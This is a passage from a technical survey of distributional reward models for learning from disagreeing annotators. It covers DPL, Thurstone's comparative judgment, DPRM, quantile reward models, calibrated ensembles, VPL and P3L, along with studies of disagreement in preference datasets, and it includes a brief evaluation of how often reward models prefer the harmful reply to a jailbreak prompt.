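ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39

and the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

Now suppose the grant information is worth only +2 to low-income users. The average utility is −0.4, so leaving it out would be right by this standard. Every user still votes the same way, and the reward model learns the same score difference, because the comparisons don't record the size of the benefit.

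Theorem 3.4 shows that any algorithm that learns only from pairwise choices can have this problem, not just Bradley–Terry. The proof uses two answers, one of which is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the other answer is worth +3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of +1. In another, it is worth +1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the people prefer each answer, so however many pairwise choices the algorithm gets, it must learn the same ranking for both and will be wrong about at least one.

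Halpern and colleagues extend the argument to people who choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model. They also describe ways to collect more informative data. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the different types of annotator in a population. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose. It relies on a psychological model in which people tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other.

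Sometimes ordinary training does recover the order of average utilities. Theorem 3.2 gives a sufficient condition. Call the difference between an answer's utility in a given context and its average utility the residual:

ε(a) = u(a, z) − ū(a)

The learned ranking matches average utility if the residuals are independent between answers and have the same distribution for every answer. (The theorem also excludes some unusual distributions.) Annotators who agree except for random slips of similar size would meet this condition.

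The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition. Mentioning the grant has a residual of +8.8 for low-income users and −2.2 for the others, while leaving it out has a residual of zero for everyone. Many real disagreements probably violate the condition too. Someone who likes short answers will tend to like all of them, so her residuals are not independent. The ranking may still be right in such cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

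It isn't enough for majorities to favour the better answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with three answers:

| Answer | Utility | Average utility | Borda count, including self-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

The 10 per cent who value B at only 1 are among those who value A at 0. In every pair, most people prefer the answer with the higher average utility, but the reward model still ranks B above A. B's 90 per cent support against C more than makes up for its 40 per cent support against A.

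Another way to see the difference is to turn each person's utilities into percentile ranks. An answer that someone likes better than 90 per cent of the alternatives gets about 0.9 from that person, whether she likes it slightly better or much better. The Borda count is the average of these ranks. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that, when utilities roughly follow a bell curve, using ranks reduces the influence of very strong preferences. That is bad for the students who need the grant, but the researchers add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

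*The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a related effect when each annotator chooses with Bradley–Terry randomness. Under simplifying assumptions, standard training produces an average of the annotators' utilities, weighted by how variable each annotator's choices are. Someone who splits evenly between two answers has a variance of 0.25, while someone who chooses the same answer 95 per cent of the time has a variance of about 0.05. On average, unsure annotators therefore have more influence than confident ones.

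### Two models that predict distributions

DPL replaces an answer's single score with an estimate of how u(a, z) varies with z. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two versions, both trained on the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model.

The mean-and-variance model predicts a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a) for each answer, which together define a normal distribution. When an annotator prefers a to b, the loss is

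loss = −log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If a's mean is one point higher than b's and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 76 per cent of people prefer a. If a's standard deviation is 3, the prediction falls to 62 per cent. A divisive answer can therefore have a higher mean without the model predicting that nearly everyone will choose it.

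The categorical model divides the utility scale into n evenly spaced values and predicts a probability qᵢ(a) that answer a has value i. The chatbot experiments used ten values. The loss when an annotator prefers a to b is

loss = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ(a) qⱼ(b) w(i, j)

where w(i, j) is 1 if value i is higher than value j, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum is the probability that a random value for a beats a random value for b. This version can represent two separate groups, for example by putting most of the probability near the top and bottom of the scale. In training, the researchers added a small bonus for spreading the probability out, because it made training more stable.

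To measure how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, they adapted r², a familiar statistic from regression:

r² = variance of μ(a) across answers / (variance of μ(a) across answers + average variance within answers)

If the means have a variance of 4 across answers and the variance within each answer's distribution averages 1, r² is 0.8. A lower value suggests that more of the variation in utility comes from hidden context. A developer can also read the answers with a large predicted variance to find out what might be dividing annotators.

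A risk-averse developer can also use the predicted distribution to choose the answer with the highest 0.01 quantile, the value that utility falls below only 1 per cent of the time, instead of the one with the highest mean. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, this quantile is about μ − 2.33s. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a safe one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their 0.01 quantiles are about −2.5 and −0.7, so the developer would choose the safe answer.

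This kind of caution can hurt a minority that has a lot to gain. With the Pell Grant utilities above, the 0.01 quantile is −1 for mentioning the grant and 0 for leaving it out, so a risk-averse chatbot would also leave it out. The developer cannot rely on DPL's predicted mean either, because DPL learns from pairwise choices and Theorem 3.4 applies to any method that does so.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

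The formula in the mean-and-variance model comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He asked how to place things like handwriting samples and children's drawings on a scale when people can only say which of two is better. He assumed that a sample's perceived quality varies around a typical value each time someone looks at it. He called the standard deviation of these perceptions the sample's "discriminal dispersion", which is large when the sample is ambiguous.

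The full law, as given by Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, is

S₁ − S₂ = x √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two samples, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions. The correlation r shows whether a judge who sees unusual merit in one sample tends to see it in the other. The number x comes from the share p of judgments that favour the first sample, with p = Φ(x). Setting r to zero and rearranging gives

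p = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

The mean-and-variance loss is the negative logarithm of this expression, with predicted means in place of scale values and predicted standard deviations in place of dispersions. This is Thurstone's Case III, which allows the dispersions to differ. His simpler Case V assumes they are equal, so each sample needs only one number.

The Bradley–Terry model is a close relative of Case V. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* credits Thompson and Singh (1967) with showing that Thurstone's approach leads to Bradley–Terry if perceptions follow an extreme-value distribution instead of a normal one. Moving from an ordinary reward model to mean-and-variance DPL is therefore much like moving from Case V to Case III, a step psychologists had worked on for decades. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932) developed a way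 to estimate unequal dispersions and compared the two cases. Burros and Gibson's *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment* (1954) offered another method that did not require the dispersions to be nearly equal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues mention a version of Thurstone's model with equal noise as one example of hidden context, but they do not connect it to their mean-and-variance loss. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) later makes the connection explicit, identifying the same reward-model formula as Thurstone's. DPL added a neural network that can predict the value and dispersion of an answer no one has seen before, whereas Thurstone estimated them individually for each sample that people had compared.

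Thurstone had also noticed some of the problems that DPL faces. He used the same equation for a single judge who compares the same samples many times and for a group of judges who each compare them once. A large dispersion may therefore mean that individual judges are inconsistent or that they differ from one another. Soft labels have the same ambiguity. For groups, he thought it safe to assume a normal distribution unless the judges were "split in some curious way" by prejudices about parts of the sample. Two opposed camps of annotators are split in this way, and the mean-and-variance model can represent them only as one wide bell curve.

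Setting r to zero is also a problem because the same annotator judges both answers. Suppose a chatbot writes two versions of a controversial joke. Their mean utilities are one point apart, and each has a standard deviation of 3 because people disagree about the subject. If the utilities were independent, 59 per cent of people would prefer the version with the higher mean. But someone who dislikes one version will probably dislike the other. With a correlation of 0.99, the full law gives 99 per cent. Both versions of DPL treat the utilities as independent, so to fit a nearly unanimous vote they would have to predict much narrower distributions, which would hide the disagreement about the joke.

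Even with zero correlation and only mildly unequal dispersions, Thurstone needed at least four samples, compared in every possible pair, to estimate all the values. Chatbot datasets often have only two answers to each prompt, so a reward model trained on them has to estimate the spread of an answer from similar answers to other prompts.

It also has no fixed unit of measurement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows, for a related model, that multiplying a prompt's scores and noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. The same is true of the mean-and-variance model. A standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another may therefore reflect different units rather than different amounts of disagreement. This doesn't affect which answer to a single prompt has the highest 0.01 quantile, but it makes an r² pooled across many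 prompts harder to interpret.

### Tests on artificial and chatbot data

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on artificial data with known utilities. The options were the numbers from 0 to 1, and the hidden context was a coin toss. Below 0.8, an option's utility was its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was twice the number if the coin came up heads and zero if tails. Every option's average utility therefore equalled its number, so the best option on average was 1.

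The Borda count orders the options very differently. Option 0.79 has a Borda count of 0.89, but option 1 has only 0.55, the same as option 0.45. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, not the average utility. The DPL models correctly predicted wide distributions for the options above 0.8, where the coin toss mattered.

The chatbot experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Each item has a conversation and two possible replies. Annotators judged some pairs by which reply was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. If a developer pools the two sets without recording which criterion annotators used, that criterion becomes hidden context.

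At first, models trained on the pooled data could infer the objective from the type of prompt and score the replies accordingly. Most prompts in the helpfulness data were ordinary requests, while many in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the dataset according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers had agreed with each other.

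They then trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels and the combined set, starting each from the seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on helpfulness, 0.77 on harmlessness and 0.53 on the combined data. The categorical model's figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both cases, the lower r² on the combined data indicated the extra conflict there. The absolute values are less informative, since 0.53 was the mean-and-variance model's result on the combined data and also the categorical model's result on harmlessness alone.

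The researchers also tested whether reward models would favour the results of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot despite its safety training. They used 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts collected by Wei and colleagues (2023). Each pair had one reply from ChatGPT and one from Claude, of which one was safe and the other harmful. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model preferred the harmful reply. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with human annotators about which of two replies was more helpful, measured on HH-RLHF's helpfulness test set.

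| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate (%) | Helpfulness accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Combined | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical DPL | Combined | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4 | 66.2 |

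The two objectives conflicted. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher in more than half the pairs, while the model trained on harmlessness almost always scored the safe reply higher, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. The standard model trained on the combined data had a jailbreak rate of 25.1 per cent. Risk-averse categorical DPL reduced this to 13.4 per cent but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points.

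The safety improvement came from ranking replies by the 0.01 quantile of the predicted distribution. When both DPL versions ranked replies by the mean, they preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard model did. In one example, a jailbreak prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful reply a higher mean than the refusal, but also a higher variance, so its 0.01 quantile was lower.

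The drop from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent is a drop from 47 harmful choices to 25. The mean-and-variance model made only nine fewer harmful choices than the standard model, a difference that could be partly due to chance. The test also covered only the reward models' choices between existing replies. The researchers did not train a chatbot with DPL and try to jailbreak it.

The hidden context in this experiment was the labelling objective, not the annotator. The researchers had created the conflict by mixing two sets of instructions, and a language model had supplied half of the labels. They did not check whether a wide predicted distribution for a reply meant that annotators would disagree about it. Their theory covers annotators with different preferences, but only later studies tested DPL against such annotators' judgments.

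## Distributional reward models after DPL, 2024 to 2026

DPL had to infer the spread of an answer's utility from comparisons, which record only the preferred answer. Later researchers trained reward models on other kinds of label, such as opinion categories, scores for separate qualities, or the share of annotators who chose each answer. The choice of label matters because a predicted distribution can only describe variation in the training data. In several of these projects, little of that variation came from disagreement between people.

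### Categories of opinion

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed the Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM) in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*. The model predicts what share of people would put an answer in each of six categories, and each category has a fixed reward.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −1.5 |
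| Not helpful | −1 | −3 |

Li and colleagues object to training on such shares with cross-entropy because it ignores how far apart the categories are, as it does with ratings on a scale. In a version of their example, 90 per cent of people find an answer helpful and harmless, and 10 per cent find it neutral and harmless. Two models both predict 90 and 5 per cent for these categories, but the first puts the remaining 5 per cent on "not helpful, harmless" and the second puts it on "not helpful, harmful". Cross-entropy uses only the probabilities that the models give to categories people chose, so both models have a loss of 0.39, even though only the second wrongly predicts that some people find the answer harmful.

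DPRM instead uses an optimal-transport loss. It works like the Wasserstein distance in the third Learning with Disagreements competition, except that it multiplies the probability moved from one category to another by the difference between their rewards. The first model's loss is 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 and the second's is 0.05 × 3.5 = 0.175.

This reward table gives both "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" a reward of −1, so moving probability between them adds nothing to the loss. The loss therefore doesn't penalise a model for confusing a pointless refusal with a useful but harmful answer.

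Li and colleagues had no dataset with many people's opinions of each answer, so they simulated one from 12,000 pairs of answers in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues had also used.

1. They asked a commercial language model to imagine a wide range of people and divide 100 per cent between the six categories. For the answer that the original annotator had rejected, the instructions said that people considered it worse than the other one.
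2. The language model then labelled the answers while playing characters such as a strict scientist, a kindergarten teacher and an aggressive politician. Each label counted as one more vote in the distribution.
3. If every vote fell in one category, they moved a tiny share, such as 0.1 per cent, to the next most likely category.

DPRM's distributions are therefore a language model's guesses about how public opinion would divide. The only human judgment that went into them was the original choice between the two answers.

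To train a chatbot, Li and colleagues multiplied each category's predicted share by its reward and added up the results. The total doesn't show how much people disagree. An answer that everyone finds neutral and harmless gets a reward of 0.5, and so does an answer that three-quarters of people find helpful and harmless and a quarter find unhelpful and harmless.

Human judges then picked the best answer from five versions of a chatbot based on Llama 2. They chose the version trained with DPRM and the optimal-transport loss 29.7 per cent of the time, and the version trained with an ordinary reward model 17.0 per cent. The figure for a DPRM trained with cross-entropy was 17.8 per cent, so in this test predicting a distribution made little difference without the new loss. Li and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, but it played some of the same characters that had supplied the training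 labels.

### Quantiles of scores

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) used datasets that score answers separately for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Its Quantile Reward Model (QRM) predicts quantiles of these scores, such as the value that 90 per cent of them fall below.

To learn the quantile τ, the model makes a prediction ŷ for each actual score y and minimises

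loss = τ(y − ŷ) if y ≥ ŷ, and (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) otherwise

When τ is 0.9, the loss for guessing too low is nine times the loss for guessing too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up to the 0.9 quantile. Suppose the model represents ten answers almost identically, but six have a helpfulness score of 0.9 and four have a score of 0.2. Ordinary regression predicts the mean, 0.62, a score none of the answers has. Quantile regression predicts 0.2 for the 0.25 quantile and 0.9 for the 0.75 quantile, so both scores appear in its predictions.

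QRM has four stages:

1. A language model with eight billion parameters, already trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model, turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Dorka doesn't train it any further.
2. For each of 19 qualities, 19 linear regressions predict the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95.
3. A small neural network, called a gating network, reads the prompt and decides how much weight each quality should get. The weights add up to 1.
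4. The model multiplies each quality's quantiles by its weight and adds them together, giving one set of quantiles for the answer.

The gating network learns from ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the mean of the final distribution as the answer's score.

Adding quantiles can hide a conflict that a true mixture would preserve, although Dorka calls the final distribution a mixture. Suppose an answer always scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. With equal weights, every quantile of the combined distribution is 0.5, so the model predicts no spread, whereas a mixture would put half the probability at 0.9 and half at 0.1.

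In 2024, Dorka reported that QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models give the better of two answers a higher score. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number for each quality, scored 90.8 with a base model of the same size, and the Bradley–Terry model that Dorka started from scored 83.6. Most of the improvement over Bradley–Terry therefore seems to come from the separate quality scores and their training data, not from predicting distributions. Dorka suspects that QRM beat ArmoRM because it handles conflicting annotations better, but the benchmark scores can't confirm this.

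QRM's distribution describes how scores vary among answers that the model represents similarly. Some of this variation may come from annotator disagreement, and some from differences in quality that the model fails to capture. Dorka does not train on conflicting labels for the same answer, leaving that to future work.

The distribution also allows a developer to penalise answers that might be very bad. Dorka's risk-averse utility is

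utility = average of −exp(−λr)

where r is a possible reward and λ sets the degree of caution. If λ is 5, an answer with a certain reward of 0.5 has a utility of −0.08. An answer with equal chances of 0 and 1 has the same mean but a utility of −0.50.

Dorka trained one chatbot on this cautious utility and another on the mean reward. The first chatbot's answers had higher values at the 0.05 to 0.25 quantiles and about the same mean. Since QRM supplied both the training rewards and these measurements, the experiment doesn't show that people would find fewer of the answers bad.

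### An ensemble that votes like the annotators

In 2025, Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed representing disagreement with an ensemble of k reward functions. Each function gives every answer a single score and votes for whichever of two answers scores higher. The functions have weights α₁, …, αₖ that add up to 1. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂, the ensemble's predicted share of people who prefer y₁ is

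p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σ αⱼ 1[rⱼ(x, y₁) > rⱼ(x, y₂)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If p* is the actual share of annotators who prefer y₁, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

The average runs over prompts and over pairs of answers drawn from a base language model.

The Bradley–Terry model could not fit the earlier example in which 60 per cent of annotators ranked three answers A, B, C and 40 per cent ranked them B, C, A. Two reward functions, one for each ranking and weighted 0.6 and 0.4, match the votes on every pair.

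A developer could train a separate chatbot on each function, which would preserve the disagreement through the final stage of training. The developer could then show users answers from several chatbots, let each user choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights.

#### How many functions it takes

An ensemble containing every annotator's reward function would be perfectly calibrated but far too large to use. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for any ε, some ensemble of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, is ε-pairwise calibrated.

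In the proof, k annotators are drawn at random and their reward functions get equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers y₁, the share in the sample has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The same bound applies to the average over all pairs, so at least one sample must have an average squared error of 1/(4k) or less. For ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, 25 functions are enough, however many annotators there are.

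Developers can't use the theorem to find such an ensemble, because nobody knows the annotators' full reward functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with a limited set of answers and exact vote shares, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

An ensemble might also include a function that matches almost nobody's preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing such outliers does limited damage to calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people are deeply divided. Suppose even the best single function disagrees with a random annotator on 25 per cent of comparisons. If the cut-off for outliers is at least three times that rate, only functions that disagree on more than 75 per cent of comparisons count as outliers, and the theorem still allows them to hold up to half the ensemble's weight.

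#### Training and results

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one function at a time. They train the first function on the vote shares as soft labels. They train each new function on the gap between the actual shares and the ensemble's predictions, then recalculate all the weights. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer A and the first function votes for A, the ensemble predicts 100 per cent for A. The gap of −40 points pushes the next function towards B.

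They tested ensembles of up to eight functions on four datasets that averaged 3.5 to 10 votes per comparison. The votes came from people in three datasets and from other models' scores in the fourth, PersonalLLM. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four functions matched the vote shares better than any single function could, and the gains tapered off at around six functions.

That is a low bar, because a single function can only predict 0 or 100 per cent. On a 60–40 split, its squared error is at least 0.16. An ensemble that gave equal weight to a function and its exact opposite would predict 50 per cent for every pair, and its error on the same split would be 0.01. This uninformative ensemble beats the best single function whenever the majority is smaller than 75 per cent. In MultiPref, one of the human datasets, the average majority was 63 per cent.

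An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict 60 per cent. Halpern and colleagues count only which answer each function scores higher, because they expect the order of the scores to largely determine the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

Few votes per comparison also limit what the test can measure. If the true split is 60–40 and four people vote, the observed share has an expected squared error of 0.06, so even a perfect ensemble would appear to have that much error. Halpern and colleagues show that this noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so it doesn't favour one over another.

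The functions ranked answers differently. When they ranked 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, the correlations between their rankings ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 for the MultiPref ensemble, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. However, the functions may not each represent a real group of people, because different populations can produce the same pairwise votes.

| | Half the population | The other half | Everyone's second choice |
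|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | B |
| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | A |

Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so comparisons can't show whether A or B is the compromise. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any ensemble that matches the votes, without claiming to recover the groups behind them. They note that rankings of more than two answers would provide the missing information.

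### Why comparisons do not determine the variances

A similar problem affects Gaussian reward models, which give each answer a mean and a standard deviation, as DPL's mean-and-variance version does. Suppose 76 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. All of these estimates fit the votes equally well:

| Mean of A minus mean of B | Standard deviation of A | Standard deviation of B | Predicted share for A |
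|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 76% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 76% |

The prediction depends only on the difference in means divided by the square root of the summed variances. The first two rows differ only in scale, the missing unit of measurement noted earlier, which more comparisons can't determine. A Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem because its formula fixes the amount of noise.

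The last two rows matter more to a developer who wants to know which answer is divisive. If B's mean is 0, the 0.01 quantile in the third row is about −2.3 for A and about −0.5 for B, so a risk-averse developer would choose B. In the fourth row, it is about 0.5 for A and about −3.3 for B, so the same developer would choose A. Many chatbot datasets have too few answers per prompt to determine which answer is divisive by Thurstone's method.

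*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proposes adding coarse labels for individual answers. Each label records whether an answer's utility is above a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a high threshold τ₂, which amounts to rating it bad, normal or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing the two thresholds, the normal distribution gives corresponding values z₁ and z₂, with q = Φ(z). The answer's standard deviation s and mean μ are then

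s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If an answer passes the first with probability 0.84 and the second with probability 0.16, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The model trains on these labels and on annotators' vote shares together.

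The calculation requires the probability that an answer passes each threshold, which could be the share of people who would rate it that highly. In the experiments, however, each answer's labels came from one score, given by a separate reward model or a language model acting as a judge. The researchers set the thresholds at quantiles of those scores. The labels fix the scale, but the spread they add reflects how automated scores vary between similar answers rather than how people disagree about the same answer.

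The extra labels improved accuracy in most tests. After training on MultiPref, the models with extra labels scored between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 73.2 per cent for a Gaussian model without them and 71.7 per cent for a Bradley–Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the models with extra labels scored 58.2 per cent, below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3 per cent. After training on another dataset, HelpSteer3, the models with extra labels were ahead on PPE-P too, with 61.4 to 63.0 per cent against 60.9.

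It is unclear how much of this improvement came from solving the identification problem. The extra labels also pass on some of a stronger model's judgment, and the main comparison doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model trained with the same labels. Better evidence comes from a simulation with known utilities, in which the new method recovered both means and variances and models trained only on comparisons did not.

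### Models with and without annotator identities

A reward model can avoid some of these ambiguities if it knows which comparisons came from the same person. Poddar and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with Variational Preference Learning (VPL). Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, explain that VPL gives each annotator a latent variable z, a set of numbers that the model infers from her choices. It then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to scores that depend on z:

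P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Two opposed camps can have different values of z, so the model can fit each camp's choices without averaging them. The model estimates part of what Siththaranjan and colleagues called hidden context. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* puts this model and PAL, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, in a broad family of methods that use information about annotators to learn rewards for groups or individuals.

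Training VPL requires a record of who made each choice, and a new user must answer a fixed number of comparisons before VPL can estimate her z. VPL can also suffer from posterior collapse, in which z stops carrying useful information and the model no longer distinguishes between users. Kalra and colleagues cite an earlier report of this collapse in language models and also observed it in longer and more complex control tasks.

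Their own method, P3L, learns from comparisons that don't record who made them. They developed it for simulated tasks such as driving and kitchen work, where people compare short runs of behaviour.

1. A neural network turns each run into a list of numbers.
2. For every comparison, P3L subtracts the rejected run's numbers from the preferred run's.
3. Principal component analysis finds the main directions in which these differences vary. One might separate fast driving from slow driving, for example. P3L keeps both ends of each direction, because people may want opposite things.
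4. A new user answers some comparisons, and P3L gives more weight to the directions that best predict her choices.

Kalra and colleagues report that P3L predicted new users' choices more accurately than VPL and cost much less to train. However, P3L, short for "Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning", may learn less from the crowd's preferences than its name suggests. Reversing an annotator's choice would only change the sign of the corresponding difference, and these signs affect the principal components only through the average difference. When annotators' preferences largely cancel out, the components mostly reflect which behaviours the researchers chose to compare. The information about what a new user wants then comes from that user's own answers.

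Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, returns to modelling identified annotators. Her system learns a small set of shared reward functions and represents each annotator as a set of weights on them. Each annotator's personalised model then ranks a chatbot's possible answers, and a vote combines the rankings, much as in jury learning. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, because adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result. As people's values change, a developer can add new annotators by estimating only their weights.

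Freedman tested the system on simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The make-up of the jury and the voting rule could both substantially change which answer won.

The table compares these designs with DPL. The last column gives the source of the disagreement in the experiments.

| Design | Labels for training | Output | Needs annotator identities? | Source of disagreement |
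|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | Comparisons | Normal distribution or probabilities for ten values, per answer | No | Two labelling objectives, with half the labels from a language model |
| DPRM | Shares in six categories | Six probabilities per answer | No | Simulated by a language model |
| QRM | Scores for 19 qualities, plus comparisons | 19 quantiles per answer | No | Variation in scores between similar answers |
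| Pairwise calibration | Vote shares | Weighted reward functions | No | Human votes in three datasets, model-based scores in one |
| Anchor guidance | Vote shares, plus automated quality labels | Mean and variance per answer | No | Mostly human votes, with model-based scores in one dataset |
| VPL, as tested by Kalra and colleagues | Comparisons | A reward function for each annotator | Yes | Conflicting goals in control tasks |
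| P3L | Comparisons | A reward function for each new user | No, but each new user must answer some comparisons | Conflicting goals in control tasks |
| Freedman's jury | Comparisons | A reward function for each annotator, combined by voting | Yes | Simulated annotators |

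## Annotator disagreement in preference datasets, 2024 to 2026

Several designers of distributional reward models tested them on disagreement simulated by a language model or derived from automated scores, partly because many preference datasets were released with only one label per comparison. In 2024, researchers began to study preference data much as NLP researchers had studied labels for hate speech and textual inference. They obtained individual votes, looked for the causes of disagreement and checked whether reward models could predict it. Others replied that some of these votes may not reflect preferences.

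### Identified participants and kinds of pluralism

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links people's scores for chatbot answers to information about the people themselves. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites PRISM's 1,500 participants from 75 countries as evidence that preferences among chatbot answers are subjective and depend on context. Participants scored answers during their own conversations, so PRISM is better suited to studying one person's tastes than to counting many votes on the same answer.

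Developers who know that people want different things must still decide how a chatbot should respond. For example, 60 per cent of a population might answer "yes" to a moral question and 40 per cent "no", with both answers being reasonable. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe three kinds of pluralism that a chatbot could have.

| Kind of pluralism | What the chatbot does | Main difficulty |
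|---|---|---|
| Overton (after the "Overton window", the range of views the public finds acceptable) | Presents both answers | Someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice creates false balance |
| Steerable | Answers from whichever perspective someone specifies | Broadly defined groups can turn into stereotypes |
| Distributional | Answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent | Someone must choose the population, and the chatbot will repeat its harmful opinions too |

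A reward model that predicts a distribution does not guarantee any of these. If most people score "yes" higher and a developer trains the chatbot to maximise the mean score, the chatbot may answer "yes" every time. Distributional pluralism concerns the spread of a chatbot's answers, while DPL predicts how the utility of a single answer varies.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest measuring distributional pluralism by comparing a chatbot's answers with a survey of the population. For this comparison, they list Jensen–Shannon divergence, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance, which NLP researchers also use to score predicted soft labels. They report early evidence that standard alignment training makes language models less distributionally pluralistic.

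### Individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual annotations behind the published labels of two existing datasets, with help from the datasets' creators. They did not collect new judgments.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four annotators judged each pair. They chose the better answer or called a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The public version of HelpSteer2 had only about 10,000 pairs because its creators had removed examples with high disagreement.

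A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Under a stricter definition, where each answer must have at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, the figures were 11 per cent for MultiPref and 15 per cent for HelpSteer2. Agreement was low in both datasets, at 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 on a version of kappa that gives more weight to larger differences.

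### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. The table shows how often each cause appeared. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
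|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other imitated its command line | 20 | 22 |
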